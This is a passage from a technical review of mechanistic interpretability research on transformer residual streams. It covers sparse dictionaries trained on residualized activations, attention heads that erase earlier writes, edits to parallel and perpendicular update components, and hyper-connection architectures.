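The addition definition counts all four writes as new because they are all part of the update. The main response to this problem is to train a sparse dictionary, which can give each operation its own latent, and then sort the latents. A transcoder is more useful here than an SAE trained on the MLP's output, which has only the last column and can't distinguish the second row from the third. In a transcoder, the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is negative for erasure, positive for strengthening and zero for the other two operations. In practice the signs will be less clear, because superposition can pull an encoder vector away from the feature it detects.

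The third row is a problem even for a perfect transcoder. A latent that writes $\phi$ adds something new if $\phi$ was absent, but repeats existing information if an earlier layer had already written $\phi$. The latent has the same vectors in both cases and may have the same activation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. To tell whether a particular write is new, we have to measure $\phi$ in that token's residual stream before the MLP.

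Sorting latents also works poorly when an operation affects many features at once. To shrink every feature by 10%, an ordinary transcoder would need a latent for each active feature, whereas a skip transcoder could use $W_{\mathrm{skip}} = -0.1\,I$.

Finally, training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing large writes, whether or not they are new. Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder explains about 73% of the variance in MLP outputs. If repetition, strengthening and erasure made up three-quarters of that variance, a dictionary could explain as much without any latents for new information.

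## Dictionaries trained on what an earlier state does not predict

A dictionary would use fewer latents for old information if researchers subtracted that information before training the dictionary. *ReSAE* (residualized sparse autoencoder) does this between layers, with the stated aim that each SAE encode only what is new at its layer. It uses the prediction definition, under which information is new if an earlier state does not predict it.

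These dictionaries are meant to solve a practical problem with editing a model at several depths. Each depth needs its own dictionary, but separately trained SAEs partly learn the same features. Edits made through two of them can then duplicate or cancel each other, and testing one layer at a time does not reveal this.

### The training target

The researchers first select a few layers. Let $h_m$ be the state at the $m$-th selected layer. For each pair of consecutive selected layers, they fit a matrix $A_m$ and a constant $c_m$ that predict the later state from the earlier one at the same token, then subtract the prediction:

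$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m) .$$

The first selected layer has no predecessor, so they subtract only its average state $\mu_1$.

If the selected layers are six apart, the remainder contains everything those six layers wrote that the fit could not predict, including what attention copied from other tokens.

Remainders differ in size across layers. To put them on the same scale, the researchers divide the remainders $r_m$ at each layer by a single number, their root-mean-square size $\sigma_m$, which leaves their directions unchanged. A separate SAE for each layer then learns to reconstruct $z_m = r_m/\sigma_m$ from about $k$ active latents. Reconstruction error at one layer does not affect the training of another layer's SAE.

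To get back to ordinary activations, they reverse the steps, starting from the first selected layer:

$$\hat h_1 = \mu_1 + \sigma_1 \hat z_1, \qquad \hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \sigma_{m+1} \hat z_{m+1} .$$

The prediction now starts from the reconstruction $\hat h_m$ instead of the true state, so errors pass from layer to layer. Writing $e_m$ for the error $h_m - \hat h_m$ gives

$$e_{m+1} = A_m e_m + \sigma_{m+1}(z_{m+1} - \hat z_{m+1}) .$$

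Suppose the map explains 90% of a layer's variance and the SAE explains 80% of what remains. If the map is applied to the true earlier state, the reconstruction misses 2% of the variance. If the map is applied to a reconstruction of the earlier state that missed 15%, and it carries that error forward at full size, the new reconstruction misses about 17%.

### Replacing several layers in one pass

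To test the dictionaries together, the researchers run the model and overwrite its state at each selected layer in turn. After the first replacement the model is working from a slightly wrong state. Let $\tilde h_m$ be the state that arrives at the $m$-th selected layer in this altered run. An ordinary SAE encodes $\tilde h_m$ and writes back its reconstruction. A ReSAE subtracts a prediction $p_m$ first and adds it back afterwards:

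$$p_m = A_{m-1}\hat h_{m-1} + c_{m-1}, \qquad u_m = \frac{\tilde h_m - p_m}{\sigma_m}, \qquad \hat h_m = p_m + \sigma_m\, \hat z_m(u_m) .$$

Since $\hat h_{m-1}$ is the state the model had at the previous selected layer, $u_m$ is the correct remainder for the altered run. Suppose the earlier replacement shifted that state by $\delta$, and the layers in between respond to the shift exactly as the fitted map does. Then $\tilde h_m$ and $p_m$ both move by $A_{m-1}\delta$, and the SAE receives the same input as it would have without the replacement. An ordinary SAE would receive the whole shift, which would make its input unlike those in its training data.

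Rearranging the equations gives $\tilde h_m - \hat h_m = \sigma_m\,(u_m - \hat z_m(u_m))$. Each replacement therefore adds only the SAE's error in reconstructing the remainder, but it can't correct errors already in $\tilde h_m$.

There is a second difference, which matters for reading the results. An ordinary SAE has to encode everything afresh at each selected layer with $k$ latents, including whatever the previous SAE had already encoded. ReSAEs pass earlier latents on through the maps. Leaving out the constants, the reconstruction at the fourth selected layer is

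$$\hat h_4 = A_3A_2A_1\hat r_1 + A_3A_2\hat r_2 + A_3\hat r_3 + \hat r_4 ,$$

where $\hat r_m = \sigma_m \hat z_m$. It can draw on up to $4k$ latents, and the reconstruction at the $m$-th selected layer on up to $mk$.

### Results on Pythia and Gemma

*ReSAE* compares the two kinds of dictionary on Pythia-1.4B, at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, and on the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma layers run from 2 to 26 in steps of four, six or eight, giving sets of seven, five or four layers. The researchers first fitted the maps on 500,000 tokens, then trained each dictionary, with 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens. They tried $k$ = 40, 80, 160 and 320 on Pythia and $k$ = 160 on Gemma.

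ReSAEs reconstructed the raw activations less well than ordinary SAEs did. On Pythia they explained less of the variance at every $k$, with a range of 0.780 to 0.864 compared with 0.823 to 0.902 for ordinary SAEs. They explained 0.696 to 0.832 of the variance in the remainders.

Dictionaries trained on what an earlier state does not predict had decoder directions that overlapped less than those of ordinary SAEs. The gap was widest at $k = 80$, where a latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent averaged 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs. Both averages are low enough that few latents in either family can have had a near-copy. For comparison, among 65,536 random directions in Pythia's 2,048 dimensions, the closest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.1. The gap therefore suggests a somewhat smaller overlap, but the overlap in ordinary SAEs was already small.

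The researchers measured the loss in two ways. In the teacher-forced test, each SAE encoded activations from an unaltered run, so one replacement couldn't affect the next SAE's input. In the sequential test, they overwrote the layers in order during a single run.

With teacher forcing on Pythia, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs at every $k$. At $k = 320$, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398, against 2.260 for the unaltered model. In the sequential test, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values of $k$, and ReSAEs did better only at 160 and 320.

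The Gemma results are more one-sided. ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs in both tests at all three spacings. They raised the loss by 0.026 to 0.058 with teacher forcing and by 0.743 to 1.093 in the sequential test, where ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371. Neither did well in the sequential test, where the typical probability of the correct token fell to between 34 and 48% of its original value with ReSAEs and to between 9 and 20% with ordinary SAEs.

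Other tests concerned individual latents. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recover a label, such as the topic of a news article, from a few latents. With five latents on Pythia at $k = 40$, accuracy was 0.879 for ReSAEs and 0.849 for ordinary SAEs, and the gap nearly closed by $k = 320$. On Gemma, at a spacing of four layers, accuracy was 0.840 with a single ReSAE latent and 0.786 with a single ordinary SAE latent.

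Targeted perturbation removes the latents associated with one concept and tests whether the classifier for that concept changes selectively. When the researchers removed the same number of latents in every selected layer, ReSAEs scored higher than ordinary SAEs on Pythia up to $k = 160$ and on Gemma (0.252 against 0.220). When they instead set one total number of latents to remove across all layers, the two scored almost the same on Gemma (0.118 for ReSAEs and 0.121 for ordinary SAEs).

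Spurious-correlation removal is a stricter test. Suppose a classifier of professions has come to rely on gender because the two went together in its training data. The test removes the latents associated with gender and checks whether the information about professions survives. The average scores on Pythia were as follows, with higher being better:

| Dictionary and budget | $k = 40$ | $k = 80$ | $k = 160$ | $k = 320$ |
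|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shared budget | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| ReSAE, shared budget | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Ordinary, budget per layer | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| ReSAE, budget per layer | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Ordinary SAEs outperformed ReSAEs in all eight comparisons. The researchers suggest that removing ReSAE latents at several layers together also destroys information the task needs. ReSAEs are meant to make edits at several layers work as intended, so these results count against treating them as generally better for editing.

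### Unequal information at the last layer

With ReSAEs, the loss improved while explained variance fell, which the researchers interpret as evidence that ReSAEs keep what the model uses and drop what it merely carries along. However, the two kinds of dictionary did not have the same amount of information to work with.

Later layers read only the current stream, so once a replacement overwrites the state at layer 18 at every position, layers 0, 6 and 12 can affect the output, and therefore the loss, only through that replacement. An ordinary SAE builds this last replaced state from $k$ latents, while a ReSAE can use up to $4k$. For Gemma, an ordinary SAE uses 160 latents and a ReSAE can use up to 640, 800 or 1,120, depending on the spacing.

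One could match the two at layer 18 by comparing ReSAEs at $k = 80$ with ordinary SAEs at $k = 320$, but the ordinary SAEs would probably do better. In the sequential test on Pythia, ReSAEs at $k = 80$ had not yet overtaken ordinary SAEs at the same $k$, and ordinary SAEs with four times as many active latents would presumably do better still.

This may not be the right way to match them, because both families use $4k$ latents in total to describe all four layers. Avoiding repetition saves latents for someone who needs all four descriptions. But the result then shows that passing latents forward is efficient, which is weaker than showing that the remainder contains what the model uses.

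The teacher-forced scores are also ambiguous. *ReSAE* describes teacher forcing as giving each SAE the clean activation, which leaves open whether the prediction at layer 18 starts from the reconstruction at layer 12 or from the true state there. If it starts from the reconstruction, the equations above hold, and everything in the final reconstruction has passed through a sparse code. If it starts from the true state, the map passes on a dense vector of 2,048 numbers, and the SAE supplies only what the map missed.

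This difference could explain why explained variance and loss were both lower. Explained variance was computed on the recursive reconstruction. If the teacher-forced loss came from a reconstruction that used the true earlier state, the two numbers describe different vectors, and the combination is not surprising. The sequential test avoids this problem because each prediction starts from the previous reconstruction. Its results are therefore better evidence, although the number of latents was unequal.

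### Overinteraction

The researchers also wanted joint replacements to be predictable from single ones. They defined overinteraction as the rise in loss from replacing a set $S$ of layers together, minus the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone:

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}} .$$

On Pythia, ordinary SAEs had strongly negative values, especially at low $k$, and ReSAEs were much closer to zero from $k = 80$ upwards.

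A negative value means that replacing the layers together raised the loss by less than the sum of the rises from replacing each one alone. If replacing any one of four layers raises the loss by 0.5 and replacing all four raises it by 1.2, overinteraction is −0.8. Dictionaries that lose the same information should produce negative values, because that information is lost only once. If the overlap were complete, the joint rise would be 0.5 and overinteraction −1.5. The negative values therefore point to redundancy between ordinary SAEs, as the researchers say, but this redundancy makes the joint result better than the sum would suggest. At the lowest $k$, ordinary SAEs had both the more negative overinteraction and the lower sequential loss.

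Overinteraction is also hard to compare between the two families. To replace layer 18 alone, a ReSAE needs a prediction from layer 12, whose state has not been replaced. It could use the true state there, or encode the earlier layers without replacing them. Either choice gives it more information than $k$ latents. That would reduce the single-layer damage and increase overinteraction, even if the dictionaries combined no better.

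### The missing control

With only two kinds of dictionary in the comparison, we can't tell whether the fitted map matters. The obvious control is to subtract the earlier state unchanged, by setting $A_m$ to the identity matrix. The dictionaries would then learn the combined update of the layers in between, as under the addition definition. They would also pass earlier latents forward, so they would share most of the advantages described so far. By the regression identity, all the fitted map does beyond this is remove the part of that update that is linearly predictable from the earlier state.

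None of the tests directly measures whether information is new, either. A news article's topic may have been in the stream since an early layer, so good probing scores don't show that a later dictionary represents what later layers contributed. A direct test would need a case where the researchers know which layer added the information.

### A test with a known answer

The closest follow-up, from the same research group, is *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026). They applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing noise over 50 steps. They recorded one attention layer's output at six of those steps, so denoising steps take the place of layers. A single SAE encodes the first activation and the five remainders together, which lets each latent span all six steps.

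They also worked out what subtracting predictions does to training. Let $e_i$ be the reconstruction error at step $i$ and $W_i$ the fitted map from the step before. Ignoring the rescaling, an SAE trained on remainders minimises

$$\lVert e_0 \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \ge 1} \lVert e_i - W_i e_{i-1} \rVert^2 ,$$

whereas one trained on the raw activations minimises $\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2$. Suppose an error enters at the first step and the maps carry it forward at full length. The ordinary SAE pays for it at all six steps, and the other pays once. Training on remainders is thus the same as training on the original activations with a different measure of error, one that is lenient about inherited mistakes. The same algebra applies to the summed losses of the language-model dictionaries, so lower explained variance on raw activations follows from the objective and needn't indicate that training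 went badly.

With 50 active latents for the whole sequence, the SAE trained on remainders explained 0.47 of the variance in the raw activations and 0.31 in the remainders, while the ordinary SAE explained 0.58 and 0.18, respectively. Yeung and colleagues then repeated the comparison while supplying the true activation from the previous step. The maps alone explained 0.67 of the variance at the later steps. Adding the code from the remainder-trained SAE raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary code. Access to the true earlier activation therefore reversed the ranking, so it matters a lot how the teacher-forced predictions in *ReSAE* were made.

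For the direct test, they changed the text prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A classifier then predicted the step from the change in the SAE's latents. Over 1,160 examples, its accuracy was 45% with the remainder-trained SAE and 31% with the ordinary one, compared with 25% for guessing.

Earlier switches change the image more, so the size of the change partly reveals when the switch happened. After the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, accuracy rose to 54% for the first SAE and fell to 27% for the second. Evidently, which latents changed also indicated the timing. Separate SAEs for each step, trained on the same remainders, reached 63% before any scaling, partly because each of their latents belongs to one step by construction.

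This is better evidence of newness than anything in the language-model study, but part of the effect depends on the coordinates. By the main measure, 64% of the remainder-trained SAE's latents acted mostly at a single transition, compared with 4% of the ordinary SAE's. Using plain differences between steps instead of the fitted maps, the figures were 59% and 37%.

In the same study, using the previous activation unchanged as the prediction explained 57% of the variance at later steps, and the fitted maps explained 67%. This comparison doesn't establish how much a fitted map would add in the residual stream, because each state in the stream is the previous state plus an update, whereas the attention outputs at two denoising steps are separate vectors. Yeung and colleagues did not report a dictionary trained on the plain differences between steps.

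### Predicting from earlier tokens

A ReSAE treats as new whatever attention brings in from other tokens, because its map receives only one position. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does almost the reverse, staying at one layer and treating as old whatever the activations at earlier tokens can account for.

They first projected activations onto the space spanned by the activations at preceding tokens, which captured up to 80% of their variance when the context was 500 tokens long. For comparison, 500 random directions would capture only 22% of the variance of a random vector in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The number of dimensions needed to describe activations also grew steadily with position in the text. An ordinary SAE accounts for neither pattern, because it encodes every token separately and its sparsity setting does not depend on position.

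Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ into two parts that share a dictionary $D$:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}, \qquad z_{n,t} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(D^{\top}(x_t - D z_{p,t})\big) .$$

An attention layer produces the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average of codes for the earlier tokens. The novel code $z_{n,t}$ is an ordinary sparse code for whatever the predictable code does not explain. Training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the total error, and only the novel code has to be sparse.

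What counts as "predictable" here depends partly on the activation being explained, because the attention layer uses $x_t$ itself as the query that helps choose which earlier tokens to average. Suppose a text has been switching between French and English, and the current token is French. The layer can use the query to pick out the earlier French tokens, so the language counts as predictable even though the earlier tokens alone would not be enough to forecast it. A ReSAE's regression, by contrast, receives only the earlier state.

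On activations from about halfway through Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 79% of the variance on web text. The predictable part made up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length, depending on the kind of text, but alone explained only 11 to 17% of the variance. The novel part alone explained 64 to 66%. This could happen if the predictable part contains a large vector shared by most tokens, which adds length but no variance.

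The two codes behaved differently. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and used CKA to measure how similar each code was to each half. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 with the slow half and 0.75 with the fast half. Ordinary SAEs were more similar to the fast half (0.54) than to the slow half (0.35 to 0.37).

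In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while novel codes and ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. The researchers also gave the model random walks on a small graph with an everyday word at each node. A plot of the predictable codes reproduced the shape of the graph. Replacing the last token's representation with that of another node shifted the model's predictions as expected from the graph for four of the nine nodes. Such edits did not work with any other code.

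A third test used sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. In the predictable code, the similarity between subject and verb was nearly the same in these sentences as in unambiguous versions, while in the other codes it varied a lot. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable code captures the correct parse. But a code that changes slowly from word to word would probably look stable in this test even if it did not reflect the grammar.

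### A dense code and an unstable split

The objective doesn't set how much each part should explain, so the two compete during training. Lubana and colleagues found that the novel part learned faster at first, but the predictable part later became dominant. In some runs, the novel part then suddenly became dominant again, and the predictable part explained nothing. This was rare in Gemma but frequent in Llama, until they switched the novel code to a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of tokens.

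The split also depends on the layer, and about four-fifths of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. The researchers think this is due to the model, which may discard context in its later layers as it forms its next-token prediction. If so, the share of "new" information rises with depth, even though the ReSAE group and others find late states easy to predict from earlier layers.

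Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the only independent retraining of the method, as a comparison for their own. It explained less of the variance than an ordinary SAE on both models they tested, with 0.623 against 0.729 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.913 against 0.931 on Pythia-160M. The original study had found no such gap. Less tuning may account for some of it, because the training is delicate and Luo and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

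Their number of active entries is harder to dismiss. The combined code had about 2,660 active entries per token on Pythia and 3,680 on Gemma, more than either model has dimensions. Keeping only the 20 largest contributions reduced explained variance to 0.238 and 0.294. The novel latents can be read one at a time like those of an ordinary SAE, but the predictable part can't. Comparing the combined code's reconstruction with that of a 20-latent SAE is therefore a poor way to judge how well either one explains the activation. The attention module also adds about a billion parameters.

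Luo and colleagues instead let each latent carry its own past forward. If $a_j^{(t)}$ is the sparse activation of latent $j$ at token $t$, the decoder uses a running average

$$s_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, s_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} ,$$

in which training sets $\lambda_j$ separately for every latent. Most latents learned values near zero and responded only to the current token. A few learned high ones. A Gemma latent for cosmology, for instance, had a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so its contribution halves about every eight tokens. Reconstruction was close to that of an ordinary SAE, at 0.725 on Gemma and 0.933 on Pythia. No separate predictor decides what is old, which avoids the competition, but the method can represent inheritance only as gradual fading.

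*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) encourages consistency between neighbouring tokens without subtracting anything. When the researchers joined four unrelated texts, most of the leading latents switched at the boundaries. Some stayed active into the next text, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model retains earlier context. The same result would be weaker evidence in a Persistent SAE, where some carry-over is built in.

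It is too early to say which approach is best. *Crosscoding Through Time*, which extends crosscoders across token positions, reports that its method beats conventional and temporal dictionaries on both synthetic tasks but on only two of the four real-world tasks.

### New across layers or across tokens

The two kinds of prediction can disagree completely about the same information. Take the state after layer 12 at "gave" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", and suppose that layer 6 is the previous selected layer:

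| Information at "gave" | Predictable from layer 6 at "gave"? | Predictable from earlier tokens at layer 12? |
|---|---|---|
| The current word is "gave" | Yes | No |
| The scene is a store, copied by attention in layer 9 | No | Yes |
| The text is in English, written by layer 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mary is the one receiving something, computed in layer 10 | No | No |

The entries are idealised, but they show why the novel code in *Priors in Time* can't be used to find out what a layer added. That code would include the identity of the current word, which has been in the stream since the embedding. A ReSAE would leave out the word's identity but include the store, which the model had already represented at another token.

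To find what the whole model computes between two layers, one could subtract both predictions and train a dictionary on the remainder. In the example, only the last row would remain. The result would depend on two fitted predictors instead of one, and each could remove part of a new feature that correlates with something older. *ReSAE* warns of the same problem if its linear map is replaced with a stronger one.

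## Experiments that edit the stream or change how it is built

Regressions and dictionaries describe activations that a model has already produced. To learn how the model uses old and new information, researchers have to intervene. They can edit the stream during a run and let the later layers process the result, or train models that combine layer outputs differently.

### Six heads that erase an earlier one

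Elhage and colleagues found neurons and heads whose weights could delete information. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, observed a deletion in a running model, GELU-4L. The model has four layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional stream. By their definition, erasure occurs when one component writes a vector to the stream, later components use it, and another component then reads the vector and writes its negative.

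To track how much of a written vector $b$ is still present in a later state $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} .$$

It is 1 if $a$ equals $b$ plus any vector perpendicular to $b$, and 0 if $a$ no longer has any component along $b$.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of one head in layer 0 stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote it through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 during the attention step of layer 2. Six of layer 2's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91% of the earlier head's output. The share removed was below 70% on a quarter of tokens and above 113% on another quarter, which means the heads sometimes removed more than the earlier head had written.

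The six heads could be writing in the opposite direction by coincidence, especially in a crowded stream. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the layer 0 head's output from the states that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, and left everything else unchanged. If the heads were responding to that output, they should have stopped cancelling it. They mostly did, and the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The ratio fell again after layer 2 in the altered run, so later components seem to contribute to the erasure too.

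This erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading, because the method attributes the layer 0 head's full output to that head and the cancellation to other heads. Across 30 samples, the contributions of the layer 0 head and the cancellation to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70. For each unit attributed to the layer 0 head, the erasing heads' response to that head's output subtracted 0.61 on average.

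The researchers then wrote prompts on which the attribution looks convincing. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution shows the layer 0 head favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so the head can't have been responding to the text about the cupboard. Three other prompts gave the same result. The same replacement strongly affected other heads with high attributions.

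Along the directions tested, this head writes nearly the same thing whatever the text. That may explain how attention heads can erase it even though they copy from other positions. If the same vector is present at every position, any weighted average of positions contains it at full strength, so a head can cancel it without attending to any particular token. The six heads would then be removing mostly a fixed vector, not information about the prompt. Their output would still be new under the addition definition, but a regression would absorb it into the constant term.

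Janiak and colleagues demonstrate the first and third steps of their definition but do not identify which components use the vector in between. They also studied only one head in one small model. Csordás and colleagues measured negative cosine similarities in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, which are consistent with erasure. But a cosine doesn't show which earlier write a layer is cancelling, or whether the layer would stop if that write were missing.

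### Channels one or two dimensions wide

The layer 0 head's output was easy to track because the researchers followed the whole vector, but a later component may depend on only a small part of what an earlier one wrote. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such parts in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found how the model arrives at "Mary". A head in layer 3 detects that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this signal to stop a "mover" head in layer 9 from attending to "John", so the mover head copies "Mary" instead.

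The composition score from the 2021 framework, which compares whole weight matrices, did not reliably pick out these known connections. Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} .$$

Each term reads the stream along one direction and writes along one direction, with strength $s_i$. There are 64 terms because a head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions. In one inhibition head, one term's match with what the mover head reads was five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-detecting head in layer 3 reached the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. The researchers found no comparably narrow channel in their third test case, a connection between an earlier head and the keys of an induction head.

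To test whether the model uses these channels, they set one $s_i$ to zero and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-matching term generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four inhibition heads. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the term's writing direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name in the sentence, which indicates that the channel carries a position in the prompt rather than the name itself.

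A related three-dimensional subspace helps GPT-2 locate items in a list. When a prompt lists many objects, they crowd this subspace and the model often fails to recall the right one. Edits based on this finding often raised accuracy on this recall task by over 20%.

If variance were spread evenly across a 768-dimensional stream, each direction would hold about 0.13% of it. A reconstruction could therefore explain 99.8% of the variance and still lose the signal that determines which name the mover head avoids.

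### Removing the parallel or the perpendicular part

He and colleagues edited every layer at once. They split each update by the direction definition and rescaled the parallel and perpendicular parts separately:

$$\tilde u = s_{\parallel}\, u_{\parallel} + s_{\perp}\, u_{\perp} .$$

Setting both factors to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting one to 0 removes that part.

In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part of the attention updates raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) by tens of thousands. Removing it from the MLP updates raised perplexity by millions. Removing the parallel part did much less damage. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the parallel part of the MLP updates raised the loss by 0.12, while removing the perpendicular part raised it by 16.0.

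This asymmetry follows partly from the definition. Normalisation cancels the effect of a purely parallel update on the next sub-layer's input, so removing the perpendicular part of every MLP's update is close to removing the MLPs. The parallel part occupies only one of the $d$ dimensions.

Parallel edits did less damage still inside the attention sub-layer, under one condition. Before a head's output reaches the stream, it is a weighted average of value vectors $v_s$ from the current token $t$ and earlier tokens. He and colleagues split this average relative to the current token's own value $v_t$. The average includes the token's own contribution, $a_{tt} v_t$, which is entirely parallel to $v_t$, so removing the parallel part deletes it. In a second version, they set this contribution aside and edited only what came from other tokens. The table gives average accuracy on seven short benchmarks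 after complete removal of the parallel part:

| What the edit removes | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 73.4 |
| Parallel part of the attention update to the stream | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Parallel part of the values, own contribution included | 53.4 | 63.4 |
| Parallel part of the values, other tokens only | 60.1 | 73.3 |

The stream edit had its own baseline run, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others. Editing in value space disrupts the model less than editing the stream if the token keeps its own contribution, and more if it doesn't. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. In Qwen3-0.6B, the less disruptive value-space edit changed the attention output by 49% of its length, compared with 25% for the stream edit.

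Results were worse on longer texts. He and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on RULER, a set of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. Halving the parallel part of what other tokens contributed lowered accuracy by 0.2 points with a context of 4,000 tokens and by 2.4 points with 12,000. Removing it completely lowered accuracy by 11 and 17 points respectively. Also removing the token's own contribution increased the losses to 26 and 40 points.

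Small models were more sensitive to halving the parallel part while keeping the token's own contribution. At 4,000 tokens, this lowered scores by 5.3 points for Gemma-3-1B and 4.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B, but by at most 0.5 points for the four tested models with at least 3 billion parameters.

### What a tolerated edit can hide

The RULER scores indicate that the parallel part of what other tokens contribute probably carries useful information, although the short benchmarks alone might have suggested otherwise. An edit can look harmless because the test seldom requires the information that the edit removes.

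Removing a component's output can also look harmless because the same information exists elsewhere. Suppose two heads both write that Mary is the recipient, and either head's output is enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, even though both contained the information.

Effects from different heads can also cancel, so their joint effect can be small even when the parallel parts of individual heads matter. When He and colleagues removed the parallel part from one head at a time, some removals raised the loss and others lowered it. Removing it from all heads in a layer at once had much less effect than the sizes of the separate effects would suggest.

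Finally, editing a component tests whether the model depends on it, not what information could be decoded from it. In the earlier quotation example, the amount of rescaling carries information even if nothing later in the model uses it. Showing that the parallel part carries no information about some property would require trying to predict the property from it and failing.

Dependence also varies with training. He and colleagues trained models from scratch with the parallel part of attention removed throughout. At 296, 436 and 528 million parameters, these models reached a lower validation loss than ordinary ones. For two larger sizes, trained on about 105 billion tokens, they report average accuracy on six benchmarks:

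| Version | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| Parallel part removed from the attention update | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Parallel part removed from the values | 59.2 | 61.7 |

The value-space version here also removes the token's own contribution. This edit lowered the pretrained Qwen3 models' scores by 8 to 10 points. Models that never had the parallel part did slightly better on average, although the 1.4-billion-parameter model's BoolQ score fell from 65.1 to 62.8. The plain residual connection already carries a token's own information forward, so a model can learn to do without a second copy from attention. The edit hurt the pretrained models because they had learned to use that copy.

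### Several streams with learned mixing

Other researchers have changed the residual connection itself. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single stream at each position with $n$ parallel ones, which start as copies of the embedding. Let $X^{\ell}$ be a matrix with one row per stream, and let $\ell$ count attention and MLP sub-layers separately. The update is

$$X^{\ell} = M^{\ell} X^{\ell-1} + \omega^{\ell}\, F^{\ell}\big(\rho^{\ell} X^{\ell-1}\big) .$$

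The row vector $\rho^{\ell}$ combines the $n$ streams into one input for the sub-layer $F^{\ell}$, and the column vector $\omega^{\ell}$ determines how much of the sub-layer's output goes to each stream. The $n \times n$ matrix $M^{\ell}$ mixes the old streams with one another. Training sets all these weights, and in the "dynamic" version they also depend on the token. With $n = 1$ and all weights equal to 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary residual stream.

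Zhu and colleagues trained open OLMo models on 500 billion tokens. With four streams, the validation loss of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 2.581 to 2.559, and its average benchmark accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.0%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions rose from 41.8% to 47.8%. The extra weights increased the parameter count by less than 0.04%. A single stream with learned weights performed slightly worse than the ordinary design.

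They then worked out how much each sub-layer's output contributes to the input of every later one. In an ordinary transformer, these contributions each have weight 1. In the trained OLMo model, sub-layers drew mainly on the outputs just before them and on a few of the earliest. The outputs of early attention layers mostly faded quickly. The token embedding contributed to most sub-layers but had almost disappeared from the final state. OLMo-1B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an embedding left in the final state would push the model towards repeating the current token. An ordinary transformer could remove it only by adding its negative to the stream. The result suggests that erasure would be useful in a model of this size, but not that ordinary models do it.

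Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a study from DeepSeek, examined what happens to old information over many sub-layers. Unrolling the update gives

$$X^{L} = M^{L} \cdots M^{1} X^{0} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} M^{L} \cdots M^{j+1}\, \omega^{j} F^{j} .$$

Every earlier contribution passes through a product of mixing matrices, and this product can grow or shrink rapidly. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, and the training loss jumped after about 12,000 steps.

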